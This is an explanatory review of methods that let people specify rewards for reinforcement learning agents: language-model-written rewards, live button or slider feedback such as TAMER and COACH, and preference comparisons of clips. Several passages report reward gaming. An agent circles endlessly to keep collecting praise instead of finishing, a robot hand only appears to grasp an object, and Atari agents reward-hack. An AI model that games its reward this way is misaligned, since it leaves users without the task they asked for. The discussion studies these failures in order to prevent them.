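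The method assumes the task already has a reward for completing it, and the language model writes only additions to that reward. The model receives the task description, parts of the program code, a list of subtasks, the user's wishes and advice on how large the new rewards should be. For each version of the reward, the researchers had GPT-4o write 24 candidates. The software discarded candidates with faulty code, trained agents on the others, and kept those that still completed the task.

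| Simulated task | Wishes | Flat rewards | Hierarchical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all of one supply type before the other; avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Apples and eggs | Alternate the two; keep away from a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Salad | Chop the ingredients in a set order | 10% | 92.9% |

Each percentage is the share of the remaining agents that followed every wish as well as possible. In the salad task, a flat reward can express the chopping order, and one written by hand worked perfectly. But the language model usually failed to write such a reward because it had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the robot was chopping. It almost always succeeded when subtasks such as "chop onion" were available by name.

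In the egg task, the flat rewards penalised the robot for being near the stool only when it picked something up or put it down. The resulting agents scored −35.2 for avoiding the stool, worse than the −23.4 scored by agents trained without any instruction about it.

These figures exclude candidates that failed to complete the task. In the rescue task, 13 of the 24 candidates delivered the supplies, and 9 of those 13 (69.2%) also followed the wishes. The software had a test only for delivery, so a user would have to watch the 13 agents to find the 9 that followed the wishes.

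Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people online for a user study and kept the answers of the 30 who passed checks that they had read the wishes properly. Each person watched videos from either the rescue or the salad task and rated how well the agent followed the written wishes, from 1 to 5. Hierarchical agents scored 4.76 for finishing one supply type first, compared with 2.42 for flat agents, and 4.47 for following the chopping order, compared with 1.70. The two kinds of agent got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. The researchers had written the wishes and sorted them into the hierarchy's two levels themselves, so the study doesn't show whether a non-expert could do either.

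### Letting a model compare imagined results

A language model that writes a reward function in one go has to guess how many points each thing is worth. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that breaks this guess into many smaller judgements.

In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder in the task and the other a facilitator. They select a few features to measure, write code for each, and estimate the range of values each could take. For the tidying robot, the features might be the number of objects put away and the minutes spent close to people.

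In the second stage, the software makes up pairs of results by drawing random values from those ranges. No robot moves, and nothing has to run in a simulator. One pair might be:

- A: 12 objects put away, 10 minutes close to people
- B: 8 objects put away, 0 minutes close to people

A language model reads the user's description and picks the better result. If w₁ is the weight of an object and w₂ the weight of a minute close to someone, choosing B means that

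8w₁ > 12w₁ + 10w₂

so w₂ < −0.4w₁. If putting away an object earns 1 point, a minute close to someone must cost more than 0.4. The software then looks for a pair on which the remaining possible weights disagree strongly, and asks again. Pairs differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to judge.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and highway traffic, with two target rewards for each. They ranked 500 recorded runs by the target reward and again by the learned reward, then scored how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

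EARS had its clearest advantage on the insulin target that put health first. Given a description like one a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85, while a model that wrote the reward directly scored 0.27. The direct method did no better with a much more detailed description based on the target's code, scoring 0.21, and it scored 0.16 with no description of the aims. These are averages of three runs, and the direct method's scores varied widely.

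Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that EARS did better than direct writing in nearly all settings. The exception they name is a traffic target that combined speed, safe gaps and smooth driving, where EARS did worse than direct writing from the realistic description. Both methods did very well when the traffic target was average speed alone, which makes sense because a reward with one term has no trade-offs to get wrong. With the detailed description of that target, direct writing scored 1.00 and EARS 0.97.

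This approach requires many more requests to the language model. EARS submits each comparison three times and uses the majority answer. Its tests with error-free preferences used 1,000 comparisons, and labelling that many with a model would take 3,000 requests. That may still be better than trying out insulin doses on patients.

The researchers also didn't test the learned rewards by training agents on them. The 500 runs came from agents trained on the target reward, so they may not include the strange behaviour an agent would discover by exploiting a mistake in the learned reward. A language model also wrote the descriptions from the target rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could make sense of imagined results that might be physically impossible.

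### Asking the user about the trade-offs

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose asking a person to make such comparisons. Their three-step process is meant to help a non-expert turn a plain description of a task into a reward function.

The first step is to list the aims of the task and keep asking why each one matters. Someone planning a car journey might start with avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes. Both serve the more basic aim of keeping the cost down, which the software can measure as the price of the trip. For the tidying robot, "don't vacuum near the bedroom" might lead to "let people sleep", and then to a measurable outcome such as how often someone wakes.

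The second step removes outcomes that the reward doesn't need. The user, an expert, or possibly a program draws a diagram showing which outcomes cause others. An outcome is covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, if only noise and light wake people, a reward that includes both can leave out waking. A standard algorithm then finds a minimal set of outcomes that covers the whole diagram. The result depends on the diagram. If the robot can also wake someone by bumping into the bed, but the diagram omits that cause, the reward won't account for it.

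The third step sets the weights. The software invents two results, as EARS does, and asks which is better. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have given the other answer. By choosing questions that cut through the middle of the remaining possibilities, the software needs on the order of

n log κ questions, where κ = nR/ε

Here n is the number of terms in the reward, R is the size of the starting range of weights, and ε is the error the user will accept. With four terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 35. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises it to about 48. The bound leaves out a constant multiplier, so the real number of questions could be several times higher.

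The software asks only questions that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a careless answer won't show up as a contradiction. Such an answer can permanently rule out the right weights, and every later question will then refine the wrong ones.

Shi and Knox report no experiment, and non-experts have not tested the process. They present it as a step towards an interactive tool for people outside the field.

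### What the user could check

The tidying request leaves several choices open, and these methods resolve them differently. A user watching the robot would easily notice some of these choices but wouldn't discover others until something went wrong.

| What the request leaves open | What the model might choose | Where the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as tidy | Every toy goes in the box, including a half-built castle | In a video, if the scene includes a castle |
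| What counts as disturbing | Coming within two metres of a person, but not making noise | In a list of features written in plain language |
| Who "anyone" includes | Only people the robot can see | In a video with someone asleep next door, or in a list of what the robot senses |
| How much tidying is worth a disturbance | 5 points per object, minus 2 per step near a person | In a direct question comparing two results |
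| How much delay matters | A discount factor of 0.99 | In the settings, if the tool shows them |

Reward code contains nearly all of these choices, but most non-experts can't read it. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the instruction was to avoid the stool when handling eggs. The model set a distance of 1.5 and a penalty of 2. A viewer could see the robot keep clear of the stool, but couldn't tell from one video whether it would still do so when a detour took much longer.

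People can make rough choices between rewards by watching videos. In an experiment in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), seven volunteers compared generated rewards using only videos of robots trained with them. One volunteer judged how fast humanoid robots ran by how soon they left the picture. In the fourth round, this volunteer chose the second-best reward, which scored 6.36 against 6.81 for the best, but the chosen rewards still improved from round to round.

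Tools could also show users more of the model's interpretation before training. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that a language model could first translate a description of an environment into a simple formal language. The user could correct this translation before the software builds a simulator. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot detects which features a person's teaching left unclear and asks for comparisons that focus on them, so a tidying robot might ask about noise before it wakes anyone.

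### Can words contain enough?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete, particularly for teams of agents. In their view, turning an intention into a formula always loses something. A phrase like "collaborate efficiently" implies smooth handoffs and little duplicated work, and a language model has learned these associations from its training text. People can also read and approve an aim stated in words more easily than a set of reward weights.

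This argument is strongest where the missing details are common knowledge. For example, a user shouldn't have to tell a robot that tidying doesn't include throwing the toys out of the window. But a user can approve a sentence without approving the reward that a model writes from it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may write quite different rewards from the same words. They propose five experiments to test their claims.

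A description of a task may not contain all the information a reward needs. *Masked IRL* (2025) calls both language and demonstrations insufficient on their own and combines them. In its example, a person tells a robot, "Stay away from my laptop". This tells the robot that the laptop matters, but not how far away to stay. A demonstration shows a distance, but may not show whether the person was avoiding the laptop or something else on the table.

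The pandemic descriptions written for EARS show the same gap. The realistic one gives the goals as few critical cases and few restrictions, carefully balanced. The detailed one specifies that one more percentage point of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown. A model can't work out that exchange rate from general knowledge, because it is a value judgement on which reasonable people would differ.

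Direct writing often did poorly even when the description included the exchange rates, so missing information can't be the whole problem. Part of the failure lies in turning a clear description into a reward, and better models may fix that part. They could also guess better what most people want, but a particular user's trade-offs still have to come from that user.

### Who wrote the descriptions

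Almost all of this evidence comes from descriptions written by researchers or language models. Across the studies in *Eureka*, Qian and colleagues, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, the 57 people from outside the research teams all judged videos, and none wrote a description that an agent learned from.

It is feasible to study prompts that users write themselves. In the *SkillComposer* (2026) study, people with little or no programming or robotics experience wrote as many prompts as they liked in sessions of about 75 minutes. However, the language model wrote the robot's program directly, without reinforcement learning, so users could see the effect of a mistake without first having to train an agent on a reward.

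People's mistakes with blocks and goal lists suggest that non-experts' descriptions may well differ from researchers' in important ways. A language model might recognise "pick up the coffee" as a step towards delivering it, but it would have more difficulty with a case the user never mentioned.

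## Rewarding and punishing an agent while it learns

Someone who describes a task in advance has to foresee the cases that matter. Live feedback removes some of that burden, because the user watches the agent and reacts to what it does. A householder who never thought to mention the cat can object when the robot vacuum moves towards it. But a button press conveys much less information than a sentence. The software has to infer which action the user meant, and whether the user was judging what the agent had done or suggesting what it should do next.

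### From a press to a change in behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied live feedback using a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on something else. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1.

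The player can send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up to make a green bar or down to make a red one, then releasing the button. If the player clicks on an object first, the reward is marked as being about that object. The player can't give commands or move anything.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After every action, the algorithm updates one entry:

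Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q in the next state − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, including anything the player has just sent. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves each time. For Sophie, α was 0.3 and the discount factor, γ, was 0.75.

If every estimate is still zero and the player sends +1 when Sophie adds flour to the bowl, the estimate for that action rises to 0.3. The player sees no immediate change, because Sophie has already moved on to the next state. On the next attempt, the estimate for the action that leads up to adding the flour also rises, to about 0.07 (0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3), because that action now leads to a state with a positive value. When Sophie reaches that state again, it prefers adding the flour to the other actions.

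The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and a press directly changes the estimate for one action in one of them. The player therefore sees the effect of a press only when Sophie returns to that state, which may be minutes later.

### What 18 players did with the reward bar

Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to train Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. All but one succeeded. The players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they weren't all beginners. The study had no group in which Sophie learned without help, so the success rate doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. The study is mainly useful as a record of how people used the bar to give feedback.

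On average, 69.8% of the rewards a player gave Sophie were positive. Most players already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that it was earning more praise as it improved. Players may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several believed it would learn better from praise. They may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

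Players also used the bar to show Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described the messages as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf isn't progress in the task, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that the players wanted Sophie to use it next. The algorithm applied the reward to her last action instead. If Sophie had just put down the eggs, a reward meant for the bowl reinforced putting down the eggs.

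Players gave more feedback over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected them to give less as the novelty wore off. By the third quarter, many were sending about one reward per action. In interviews, players described realising that their rewards were helping even when Sophie showed no reaction. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference, and the algorithm did in fact ignore which object they had clicked. People can therefore learn a good deal about an algorithm by training with it, but Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, which players gave before they had made these discoveries.

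One remedy is a separate button for hints. In the new version of the game, the left mouse button still sent feedback, while the right button pointed at an object. Before acting, Sophie would look for an action that involved that object. If only two of seven possible actions involved the bowl, right-clicking the bowl would narrow the choice to those two. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested a version with guidance in another user study and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The result fits Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's conclusion about guiding exploration.

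### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will like

Sophie's algorithm treats a person's reward as if the kitchen had produced it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that the two kinds of reward differ. A reward from the environment may come long after the action that earned it, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier action deserves the credit. A person can see where an action is leading and judge it almost at once. Their method, TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's judgement and then does whatever it predicts the trainer will like best:

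1. In state s, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a), its estimate of the human reward for taking action a in state s.
2. The trainer presses one key for good or another for bad, several times for emphasis.
3. The software works out which recent action or actions the press was about.
4. It compares the press with its estimate for those actions, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the press.
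5. If the trainer presses nothing, the estimate stays the same, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

In Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second, step 3 was easy because trainers had time to judge each placement. It was harder in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can respond. The software assumed that each press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. For a press that comes just as an action ends, this divides the credit as follows:

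| When the car took the action | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

If a trainer takes 0.8 seconds to react, all the credit goes to the wrong actions.

TAMER's estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, whereas Sophie had a separate table entry for each combination of state and action. When the trainer judges one Tetris placement with a button press, the weights change, which also changes the estimates for similar placements the trainer has never judged. The agent also doesn't need to explore at random in these games. If the trainer keeps pressing "bad", the estimate for that action eventually falls below the estimate for another, so the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone point out that this fails if there is a good action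 the trainer doesn't know about.

Nine people trained Tetris agents by giving them feedback, and by the third game their agents were clearing an average of 66 lines per game. A standard learning algorithm that the researchers tried for comparison reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

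In Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five attempts and about the same afterwards. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one, which is encouraging for non-experts, although four is a very small sample.

Knox and Stone also coached their trainers. They told Tetris trainers not to judge a move until it was complete, and suggested giving more negative and less positive feedback until the agent did what the trainer wanted, then rewarding it heavily. For Mountain Car, they told AI students to drive the car themselves first, until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. They also warned the students not to reward an action they expected but hadn't yet seen, which is close to what most of Sophie's players had done.

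### Why TAMER ignores later rewards

TAMER has a discount factor of 0, so it gives no weight to later rewards. A constructed example shows a good reason for this.

A user is training a robot to carry laundry to a basket, and the task ends when the robot arrives. The user presses "good", worth +1, for every move that looks sensible. The robot is now one step from the basket. If it takes that step, it earns 1 and the task is over. If it keeps making sensible-looking moves around the basket forever, then with γ = 0.75 it earns

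1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

An agent that maximises its return will never deliver the laundry, because the more the user praises it, the more reward it would give up by finishing. The robot that earned points for holding the coffee had the same problem, but here the user's ordinary encouragement causes it.

A more careful user might reward only the steps towards the basket and give nothing for steps away. This isn't enough. The robot can step away for 0, step back for 1, and repeat, which is worth 0.75 / (1 − 0.75²) = 1.71. The user has to punish the step away as well, or the designer has to change how the algorithm counts:

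| What the user gives | Discount factor and ending | Value of finishing | Value of stepping away and back forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for every move | 0.75, task ends | 1 | 4 |
| +1 towards, 0 away | 0.75, task ends | 1 | 1.71 |
| +1 towards, −1 away | 0.75, task ends | 1 | −0.57 |
| +1 towards, 0 away | 0, task ends | 1 | 0 |
| +1 towards, 0 away | 0.75, robot starts a new trip | 4 | 1.71 |

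With a discount factor of 0, the loop loses its advantage. If the user praises every move equally, finishing and circling both have a value of 1, and the slightest preference for finishing is enough to make the agent finish.

Knox and Stone named these loops "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) they measured how common the loops are. Trainers used two keys to teach a simulated robot a route through a 30-cell grid, where the shortest path took 19 moves. The software learned a model of each trainer's rewards and recalculated the best policy for that model about 40 times between moves, so slow learning couldn't explain a failure.

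The rewards from 86.6% of the trainers contained a positive circuit. Performance was best at low discount factors and collapsed as the factor approached 1. At high discount factors, the agents that did well had trainers who gave the most negative reward, which is consistent with the third row of the table. The habit of giving positive reward seen in Sophie's Kitchen can therefore hurt performance, although nearly all players succeeded in that game, where the discount factor was 0.75.

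Ignoring the future also has a drawback. A TAMER agent learns which moves the trainer likes, but not what goal they serve. If someone puts a chair in the hallway, the robot needs new feedback to find a way round it, because it hasn't learned that the basket is the goal. Knox and Stone describe such a trainer as having to micromanage.

They found a way to avoid this in the grid. When the robot reached the goal, the software moved it back to the start and let it count the rewards of the next trip, as in the last row of the table. Agents then learned well with a discount factor of 0.99. There was also evidence that they had learned the goal's location and not only a route to it, which would help when the usual route is blocked. However, the method relied on continually updating every cell in the grid, and in a larger world an algorithm has to concentrate on the states near the agent. When Knox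 and Stone imposed that limit, positive rewards caused trouble again, even though the task didn't end at the goal.

### Praise compared with what?

TAMER's estimate works best if trainers give roughly the same reward for the same action in the same state throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, though they hadn't tested this, and they recommended learning methods that can adapt as the trainer's rewards change.

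COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), a method from MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, builds the moving standard into its reading of feedback. As Zhang, Ji and colleagues explain in *GUIDE* (2024), COACH responds to the inconsistency of human rewards by treating feedback as an advantage, which is the difference between an action and what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average return from following the current policy from state s.

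Suppose a user is training a robot to put away cups, and values a cup on the floor at 0, on the table at 5 and in the cupboard at 10. Early in training, the robot leaves cups on the floor 80% of the time and on the table 20% of the time, for an average value of 1. Putting a cup on the table has an advantage of 5 − 1 = +4, and the user presses "good". Later, the robot puts cups in the cupboard 80% of the time and on the table 20% of the time, for an average value of 9. Putting a cup on the table now has an advantage of 5 − 9 = −4, and the user presses "bad".

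TAMER would raise its estimate for the table and then lower it, as if the user had changed their mind, even though the user has wanted the same thing all along. In COACH, each press makes the action more or less likely from that point on, so a reward followed by a punishment is not a contradiction.

Some users judge by comparison. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues, 2019), four sound designers guided an agent with a plus and a minus button. Two noticed that they were using the buttons in two ways. One explained that disliking a sound compared with the previous one was different from not liking it at all. An algorithm that assumes only one of these meanings will misinterpret some of their presses.

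The players in Sophie's Kitchen fit the comparative reading less well. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, advantages always average zero. In the early stage of the cup example, that is 0.8 × (0 − 1) + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0. A user who judged purely by comparison would give about as much blame as praise at every stage, but Sophie's players clearly favoured praise from the start. The percentages count rewards without regard to size, so a few large punishments could balance many small rewards. Still, encouragement seems a simpler explanation. Neither TAMER nor COACH accounts for encouragement, or for rewards meant as hints about the next move.

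### A score at every moment

With buttons, the software receives nothing between presses and can't easily tell a good move from an excellent one. In their system, GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues replaced the buttons with a window on the screen. The user keeps the mouse hovering over the point that matches how well the agent is doing, and the software reads off a number at every step. It adds that number to the game's own reward:

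r = r(human) + r(game)

To allow for the user's reaction time, the system matches each score to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in a bowling game, and one second earlier in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to imitate the user's scores so that it can take over scoring when the user stops.

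Fifty adults with no prior knowledge of the games or algorithms gave feedback for ten minutes, and the imitation of their feedback then continued for ten more. GUIDE made little difference in bowling. In the two harder games, its agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of agents using the same algorithm without a person, and they reached the unaided agents' level in half the time. The average success rate across all fifty trainers was also up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an updated version of TAMER.

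That second comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the mouse, because the updated TAMER learned only from human feedback, while GUIDE also used the game's reward of +10 for finding the treasure and −1 for every step. The game's reward also protects GUIDE from positive circuits, despite its discount factor of 0.99. If a user scores a step at +0.6, the total for that step is still −0.4, so wandering still lowers the agent's total reward.

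It also means that the researchers, not the users, defined the task. The researchers had already specified it in numbers, and the users helped the agent learn it faster.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each participant six short cognitive tests. The 15 highest scorers trained better agents than the group as a whole, and tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. In hide-and-seek, people with quicker reactions tended to train better agents. This may be because the software assumed the same one-second delay for everyone, and so matched slower people's feedback to the wrong moves. A tool could measure each user's reaction time first, which would be easier than selecting users with strong spatial skills.

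### Teaching people to give the expected reward

Most of this work adapts the algorithm to people, but *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) tried to adapt people to the algorithm. Participants taught a small robot arm to reach a target. The screen showed the arm's position as a dot and a movement as an arrow, and the participant dragged a slider to score that movement from that position. The robot learned from eight scores, the minimum its algorithm needed.

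The ideal score followed a formula that the participants didn't see:

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + size of the movement²)

With both distances in millimetres, a 20 mm movement that starts 30 mm from the target scores −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13. The direction of the movement doesn't affect the score, so moving straight towards the target scores the same as moving away from it.

Most people would surely score the movement towards the target higher. That would be right for TAMER, which relies on the trainer to judge where an action leads. The algorithm in this study needs only the cost of the current position and movement, and calculates the consequences itself. The same honest scores could therefore train one agent well and mislead the other, and a slider doesn't show users which kind of judgement is needed.

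Ten participants practised scoring with a blue bar that showed the ideal score beside their own, and another ten did the same exercises without it. The exercises began with the principle that equal distances deserve equal scores, then introduced direction, distance and the size of the movement in turn. Before and after the exercises, both groups taught an agent to reach a point, which the exercises covered, and to reach a line, which they didn't.

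| Change in the guided group | Error in people's scores | Error in the robot's path |
|---|---|---|
| Practised task | down 83% | down 89% (p = 0.013) |
| New task | down 64% | down 70% (p = 0.27) |

The unguided group didn't improve significantly on either task. Guidance clearly helped people teach the task they had practised. The paper's abstract also presents the 70% improvement on the new task as a finding, but a p-value of 0.27 means chance could easily produce a difference that large.

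Sun and colleagues suggest that several paths to a line earn the same reward, which would make the robot's path a poor measure of teaching. That could explain the path result, but not why the total reward also failed to improve significantly (p = 0.16), since equally good paths should earn the same total. Even the improvement in people's scores on the new task is less certain than the paper's p-value of about five in a billion suggests. The smallest p-value this kind of test can produce from ten people's before-and-after results is about 0.002, so the calculation must have treated each person's eight scores as independent.

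The new task matters most because the software can draw a blue bar only if it already has a formula for the right answer, and in that case nobody needs to teach the robot. Training participants is useful if their skill carries over to tasks without such a formula. Their scores suggest that it may, but the robot's behaviour doesn't yet confirm it.

Another ten people learned to demonstrate the right movements instead of scoring them. Their robots did better than those trained with rewards over short periods, up to about 2.8 seconds on the practised task and 0.7 seconds on the new one, but worse over longer periods. Demonstrating may therefore be a better use of a beginner's time when the movement is quick.

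### Users who find their aim along the way

All of these experiments judge the agent against a task set beforehand. The sound designers who worked with Scurto and colleagues, however, often had no such task. A synthesiser can have dozens of settings, and a designer may adjust them without a particular sound in mind, hoping to find something interesting. When users have no definite goal, it makes little sense to judge the agent by whether it learned what they intended.

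In the pilot study, an agent controlled twelve hidden settings, each with three levels, and changed one at a time. The four participants could only press plus or minus. The instructions told them to press plus when the agent moved closer to a sound they enjoyed, but they soon found other uses for the buttons. One pressed minus to mean "change sound". Another sometimes pressed a button just to see what would happen.

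The four participants enjoyed being able to forget the knobs and listen, but they soon became frustrated because they felt that the agents didn't respond properly to their feedback. Twelve settings with three levels each make 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Most participants pressed a button every 2.6 seconds for about six minutes, or roughly 140 times, so the agent could learn about only a tiny fraction of the combinations. One of the three agents they tried ignored feedback completely and changed settings at random. One participant noticed the randomness, but the other three couldn't tell the agents apart.

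The researchers then built the Co-Explorer, which uses a neural-network version of TAMER. They chose TAMER because people who are exploring may have several goals, make mistakes or try to provoke surprises, so there may be no single best policy to learn. The Co-Explorer also separates meanings that the two buttons had mixed. Users can say whether they like the direction the agent is taking, or label the area it has reached as interesting or not. They can also send it back to an earlier sound, make it jump somewhere new, let it run by itself, or turn the knobs by hand.

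Twelve professionals tried the Co-Explorer in a workshop. They first had to find five sounds that represented what the synthesiser could do, and then create sounds to match four pictures. In the first task, each person gave feedback on direction between 54 and 1,489 times. In the second, some people collected sounds they liked and made variations on them, while others let the agent lead and waited for a sound that caught their attention. One participant kept all four pictures in view and matched sounds to them as they came up. Another could imagine a sound on first seeing a picture, but found that the agent's suggestions led to new ideas.

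These users formed part of their aim while working with the agent, and a reward function that captured their wishes at the start would have been out of date by the end. Scurto and colleagues knew of no way to measure how well an agent learns from someone who is exploring, so their evidence is what people did and said. It doesn't show whether the sounds were better than those the participants would have made alone.

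Even so, the agent could fail to do what users intended. The pilot participants had no final sound in mind, but when they pressed minus three times, they wanted the agent to change direction, and it didn't. They asked for more control over where it went, and one workshop participant who was used to working quickly didn't want to spend time listening to it wander.

How much this applies outside creative work depends on the task. Someone with a robot that tidies their home might realize only while watching it that they prefer toys lined up on a shelf to toys in a box, and would want a tool that lets them change the robot's goal. A nurse using a robot to prepare a ward, however, usually knows what "ready" means before the robot starts.

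## Comparing and rating clips of behaviour

Recorded clips avoid the timing problems of live feedback, because the user can watch each one to the end before answering. The question can also be easier, since the user only has to say which of two short clips is better instead of scoring the robot on a scale. But the software still has to infer from that choice what the user wants, and the usual method relies on an assumption that many people's choices don't fit.

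### From a choice to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its current form, which developers now also use to train chatbots. Earlier researchers had trained agents from comparisons in simpler settings, often with features written by hand. The 2017 system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Three processes run side by side:

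1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software shows a person two clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The software adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to fit all the answers so far.

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch, but the reward model can score every step.

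To fit the answers, the software needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the predicted rewards in two clips, the chance that the person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each answer is

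loss = −ln(the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice)

Suppose the user picks B. If the reward model gives both clips a total of 0, it gives this choice a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises B's total to 2 points above A's, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore raises the rewards for what happened in B and lowers those for what happened in A. One answer can't show which part of B the user liked, but answers about many different clips can gradually narrow it down.

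People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Their model therefore never gives either choice less than a 5% chance. If someone carelessly picks the lower-scoring of two clips that are 10 points apart, the mistake adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10.

The software also has to choose which clips to show. It trains several reward models on different samples of the answers and shows the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues found that this method made performance worse on some tasks.

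Comparing clips takes people little time. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, but by their own judgement the result was less elegant. This is only one trick, but it is a good example of a task that is easy to recognise and hard to specify. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers worked on the same project, reported that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough.

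OpenAI also released the method as RL-Teacher, a package with a reward model, an example agent and a web app for comparing clips. A non-expert could use the web app, but someone else had to set up a server and start the training from a command line.

The reward model inherits the limits of the person's judgement, as with this project's robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting agents beat agents that only imitated demonstrations, but the researchers still found cases of reward hacking.

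### Two ways to judge a clip

The formula above assumes that a person prefers the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare this preference model with one based on regret. Regret is how much the robot gave up by not acting as well as it could have:

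regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

V*(s) is the most the robot can still earn from state s. This version of the formula applies when actions have certain effects. The chance that a person picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(regret(A) − regret(B)))

A constructed example shows how much the two models can differ. A delivery robot loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal ten moves away. It can collect each coin once, and there are none on the way to the goal. In clip A, the robot takes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it takes three moves towards the goal.

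| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 13 | 7 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Best possible total | 36 | 40 |
| Regret | 40 − 36 = 4 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Partial return gives A a 0.88 chance of being preferred, and regret gives it a chance of about 0.02.

Suppose the user wants exactly what these points describe, and picks B because the robot is heading the right way. A learner that assumes partial return treats this choice as evidence that B earned more points. If its reward model can give points only for moves, coins and the goal, the three moves in each clip cancel out and only the coins can account for the difference, so the learner assigns coins a negative value.

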